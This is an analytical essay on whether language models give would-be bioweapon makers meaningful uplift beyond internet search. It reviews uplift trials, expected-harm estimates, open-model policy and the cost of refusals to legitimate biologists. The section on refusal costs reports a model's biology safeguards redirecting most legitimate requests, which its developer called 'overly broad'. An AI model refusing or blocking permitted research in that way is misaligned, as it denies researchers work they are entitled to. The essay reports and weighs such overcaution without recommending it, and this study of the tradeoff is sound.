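The claim that people do as well with search alone is general, so one solid counterexample refutes it. The early null results from RAND and OpenAI are compatible with the claim, but also with models giving a useful amount of help. Anthropic's 2025 planning trial and the computer-based tests of Zhang and colleagues are both solid counterexamples, because people with models did far better than people with only the internet. The help may not extend to every written task, since Gupta and colleagues found no material gain in biological attack plans. In the laboratory, models probably helped novices with cell culture, but nobody has shown that they help novices complete the whole sequence of tasks.

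Models can help even when the facts are public, because using public facts takes skill and time. Someone with a search engine has to know what to look for, whereas a model can supply information the person didn't ask for. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tested a chatbot for its developer, told the New York Times that it "was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". A model can also do some of the searching. In OpenAI's trial, people with GPT-4 opened fewer web pages per question than people without it.

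Choosing the relevant facts is a separate skill from finding them. For the cloning task in the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues gave everyone the sequences of 17 pieces of DNA and of the two products they had to build. Participants only had to work out which pieces belonged together, but people with models requested the right materials about as often as people without them. The models of mid-2025 were poor at this task. A better model could tell people which pieces to use without revealing any fact they didn't already have.

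The same goes for combining sources, checking them against each other and working out why an experiment failed. A review of the field, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, recommends that future trials separately measure finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure. Unlike a single overall score, separate measurements would show which of these skills a model supplies.

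### Two ways for a refusal to be pointless

The fact that information is public isn't enough to show that withholding an answer changes nothing. In *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn sets out two principles that anyone who wants to restrict models should have to satisfy. The "Principle of Substitution" requires evidence that people can't easily get the same information elsewhere, and the "Blocker Principle" requires evidence that lacking it is a significant obstacle to making a weapon. If either is missing, a refusal achieves little.

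Internet-only trials test whether search can replace a model, but a person refused by one model may also turn to another. Reflection AI tried to test this second kind of substitution before releasing its model Beam. It gave 20 people five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus in a laboratory, using only Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, and one outlier had a large effect on the averages. Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. The trial can't show this because it had no group without a model. It was also too small to show that Beam adds nothing beyond what Kimi K3 already offers.

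Even when a substitute exists, "changes nothing" is a strong claim, because someone who has to go elsewhere may lose time, get a worse answer or attract attention. Anthropic, for example, monitors its platforms for dangerous uses of biology, so a person who tries several companies' models gives each company a chance to notice. Companies don't have that chance if the person runs a model on their own computer.

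The Blocker Principle concerns the other steps that must also succeed. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, describes a project with seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success. The chance of completing all seven is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%. If a model made one step certain, the chance would double, but only to about 1.6%. Olvera concludes that an unskilled person would still be very unlikely to succeed even if an LLM helped with some of the steps.

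1a3orn similarly argues that if knowledge accounts for 0.1% of the difficulty, a model can remove only that 0.1%. But difficulties don't add up this way when every step has to succeed. Removing one obstacle multiplies the chance of success by the same factor however hard the other steps are, and small improvements to many steps multiply together. Raising all seven of Olvera's steps from 50% to 60% would more than triple the overall chance, to 2.8%. 1a3orn is still right that the absolute gain is tiny if the other obstacles stop nearly everyone.

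### Expected harm

Whether a tiny gain matters depends on how many people try and how much damage a success would do:

added harm per year = attempts per year × (p₁ − p₀) × harm per success

Suppose ten groups a year make a serious attempt, a model raises each group's chance of success from 0.1% (p₀) to 0.2% (p₁), and each success kills a million people. The model then adds 10 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 expected deaths a year. By the standard formula for sample size, a trial would need about 23,500 people per arm to detect that increase in the chance of success. But if there is only one serious attempt per century, the same model adds ten expected deaths a year.

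A trial can estimate p₁ − p₀ at best, and only for a task that stands in for the real one. Everything else has to come from somewhere else. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research institute GovAI, makes the most detailed attempt to supply the missing numbers. It uses case studies, forecasts and interviews to estimate the risk that a lone attacker or very small group causes an epidemic. It then asks what would happen if trials found two things: that AI enabled another 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a fairly complex virus, and that it helped people write attack plans that an expert panel like RAND's would call satisfactory. These are the estimates, with 90% intervals in brackets:

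| | Baseline | If AI passes both thresholds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Science and engineering graduates able to make the virus | 1% | 11% |
| Chance of such an epidemic per year | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave somewhat lower figures, with a median of 8,000 expected deaths a year if AI passes both thresholds. The wide intervals come mostly from inputs that no uplift trial measures, such as how many people would try and how many would die. Righetti also assumes that the share of graduates who try doubles because the task becomes easier. The simple formula holds the number of attempts constant. If attempts rise from N₀ to N₁, the added harm is (N₁p₁ − N₀p₀) × harm per success.

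None of the published trials has met both thresholds. The laboratory trial is more informative here than its risk ratio suggests. The model arm's completion rate for the core tasks was 1.4 percentage points below the internet-only arm's, with a 95% interval for the difference of about −10 to +7 points. Taken at face value, this excludes a ten-point gain. But most participants were undergraduates, the tasks were easier than making a real pathogen, and the models are now more than a year old. The trial also couldn't exclude a gain of seven points, which would be most of the way to Righetti's threshold.

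The essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates around 100,000 expected deaths a year if developers let anyone download models that significantly help amateurs, about eight times the increase in Righetti's table. The scenarios differ, and according to the essay, its estimate depends heavily on the number of at least slightly competent bioterrorists. Nobody has a good count of them.

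### One answer out of 850

People in the model arm of the laboratory trial sent 23 prompts a day, or about 850 each over the 37 sessions that participants attended on average. The trial measured the combined effect of all the answers, not the effect of the single answer that a model withholds when it refuses a request.

An overall null result therefore doesn't show that every answer was harmless. Good and bad advice can cancel out, as may have happened in cloning. An answer could also make no difference to a novice stuck at a much earlier step but be dangerous in the hands of someone who needed only that answer.

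A positive result doesn't show that any particular answer is dangerous, because novices may gain mostly from having ordinary terms explained. Even if a model helps a great deal overall, refusing to state a fact found in an encyclopaedia probably achieves nothing.

A person might also have been able to look up any one answer without having time to look up all of them. If each of 850 answers saved ten minutes of searching, the total saving would be about 140 hours, nearly as long as the entire laboratory trial. People usually argue that the information is already public by pointing to one answer and the web page that contains it, which overlooks this combined saving.

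Some benchmarks test individual answers. *BioTIER* (2026), which checks whether models refuse biologically risky requests, argues that uplift trials are too slow, expensive and ethically constrained to replace such tests. But counting refusals doesn't show whether they prevent anything. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), which measures how safeguards change models' scores on biology benchmarks, says that its results are not evidence about human capability or biological risk. To measure how refusals affect what people can do, researchers could give everyone in a trial the same model and block one category of answers for a randomly chosen half. One category would have a smaller effect than the whole model, so the trial would have to be larger than any so far.

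### What refusals cost biologists

The vast majority of people who ask a chatbot about viruses are students, doctors and researchers. If one in 100,000 has bad intentions, a filter that blocks 99% of malicious users and 1% of legitimate ones would block about 1,000 legitimate users for each malicious one. That may be worth it to prevent a pandemic, but the decision should take the effect on those legitimate users into account.

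The clearest recent example is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons, but was no longer sure this was enough, so at launch it redirected most of Fable 5's biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards were "overly broad" and said it had put a quick and safe release first and hoped to narrow them. It also planned to give a few biomedical researchers access without the biology safeguards.

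In Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5% of sessions involved any redirection, but this average covers all users, most of whom never ask about biology. For a working virologist, the share could be close to 100%. The loss could also be large, since Anthropic says its own protein designers sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5, the same underlying model. But redirected researchers still got an answer from Opus 4.8, so they lost only the difference between the two models. Nobody has published a trial measuring how much researchers lose because of such safeguards, although it would be easier and safer to run than a trial of weapons planning.

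The public-availability claim also conflicts with the argument that refusals seriously hold back research. If a search engine does as well as a model, a biologist who is refused can search instead. If refusals do seriously hold back research, the model must be adding something that search doesn't provide, and an attacker might benefit from it too. Both views could be true if, for instance, models help trained scientists but not novices, or help with drug design but not with weapons. Showing such a difference between users or tasks would require evidence from trials with experts.

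### The case for openness

1a3orn wrote before the 2024 trials came out, and mainly objected to using uncontrolled experiments to justify bans on openly released models. 1a3orn also argued that even if such models added some risk, a serious policy would weigh it against the benefits. The 2001 anthrax attacks killed five people, so in this argument, if open models sped up cures for several cancers, that benefit could outweigh the harm of even a hundred such attacks.

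Kapoor and colleagues make a more systematic case. Open models let researchers inspect and modify them, spread decisions about acceptable behaviour beyond a few companies, and make it easier for others to compete. Before anyone restricts them, an analyst should identify the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, show what risk the models add, consider how easily society could defend against that added risk, and state the remaining uncertainty. Kapoor and colleagues found that six of the seven studies they assessed were incomplete by this standard. On biology, they cited the null results from RAND and OpenAI, but gave more weight to the possibility that information is not the main barrier, in which case defences at later steps towards an attack would work better.

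That last point has held up better than the null results. A check on DNA orders, for example, can stop an attacker whether the instructions came from a chatbot or a textbook. But the framework doesn't determine whether a model should be released. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it has no way to weigh benefits against risks and doesn't cover risks that nobody has thought of.

The anthrax comparison is weaker because anthrax doesn't normally spread from person to person. People who favour precaution are mostly worried about epidemics, and in Righetti's model an epidemic that takes off kills between 100,000 and 10 million people. Several commenters on 1a3orn's post objected that the concern was about future models, so the weakness of current ones was irrelevant. 1a3orn replied that the policy paper switched between the two, making claims about models in the indefinite future while recommending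 action soon.

### The case for precaution

Anthropic describes biological misuse as a low-probability, high-impact risk and says its staff disagree about how large the risk is. It gives two main reasons for concentrating on biology: an attack with a virus could spread far beyond its original target, and the material obstacles are shrinking as DNA synthesis gets cheaper and standard kits replace skilled work. If so, a growing share of what still stops people is a lack of the know-how that a model provides.

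Advocates of precaution don't need to show that models already enable attacks. Ho and Berg concluded in 2025 that developers' tests were not strong evidence that LLMs could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because the tests couldn't rule out the danger either. They also doubted that laboratory trials would settle the question, because such trials may overstate uplift by supplying equipment that an attacker would have to obtain, or understate it by ending too soon.

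This argument is most convincing when a mistake is irreversible. A company can loosen an excessive filter the following week, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded, as Kapoor and colleagues also point out. 1a3orn answers that laws are harder to loosen than filters, because regulators are risk-averse and rules tend to get stricter, so a "temporary" ban on open models might well become permanent. This objection is a good reason to write an expiry date into such a law, but it doesn't apply to a company's own safeguards.

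Secrecy is a harder problem, because biosecurity researchers often have evidence they consider too dangerous to publish, as a SecureBio employee pointed out in the discussion under 1a3orn's post. 1a3orn accepted this, but argued that an organisation seeking new laws on the basis of secret evidence must be beyond reproach in everything it does publish, and should pay critics to test its reasoning. Controlled trials partly address this, because researchers can publish the design, group sizes and results without publishing the tasks.

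### How companies and governments have used the trials

OpenAI's position has changed considerably. In 2024 it concluded from its trial that difficulty getting laboratory access or expertise was more likely to hold people back than a lack of information. By June 2025 it was warning that future models could give novices real help. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company was more worried about "replicating things that experts already are very familiar with" than about entirely new threats (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk*). Information on familiar threats is the most likely to be public, so OpenAI clearly doesn't think that public information is harmless in a model's hands. That is hard to reconcile with its response to the New York Times in 2026, unless OpenAI meant only that the particular answers the experts had received were harmless.

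The *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by a large group of independent experts, has moved in the same direction. Its October 2025 update (*International AI Safety Report 2025*) says that protocols for developing weapons may already be online but that AI can make the information more detailed, tailored or accessible. It calls the evidence "limited and contested". The 2026 edition, as quoted by ASIS International, a professional association for security managers, says that AI systems "can lower existing expertise barriers" by combining and interpreting information from the internet. Both accept that much of the information is public but not that a model therefore adds nothing. The trials support this position for written work. The 2026 wording is too confident for laboratory work, although the report came out before Hong and colleagues published their null result.

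Governments have cited the trials less consistently. In January 2024 a US advisory commission dismissed the risk, arguing that models offered nothing beyond the internet. In December 2025, according to Hindustan Times, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that major models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria from pieces of DNA. That finding is about the models' answers, and without an internet-only arm it doesn't show how much people gain from them.

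Some recent government measures make sense whichever side is right about search. In November 2026, Homeland Security News Wire listed a report in Science on new US rules for ordering synthetic DNA. The same month, Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reported that Britain had set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is meant to speed up medical research with AI and to make sure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon, so it will have an interest in measuring how much safeguards hinder that research as well as what they prevent.
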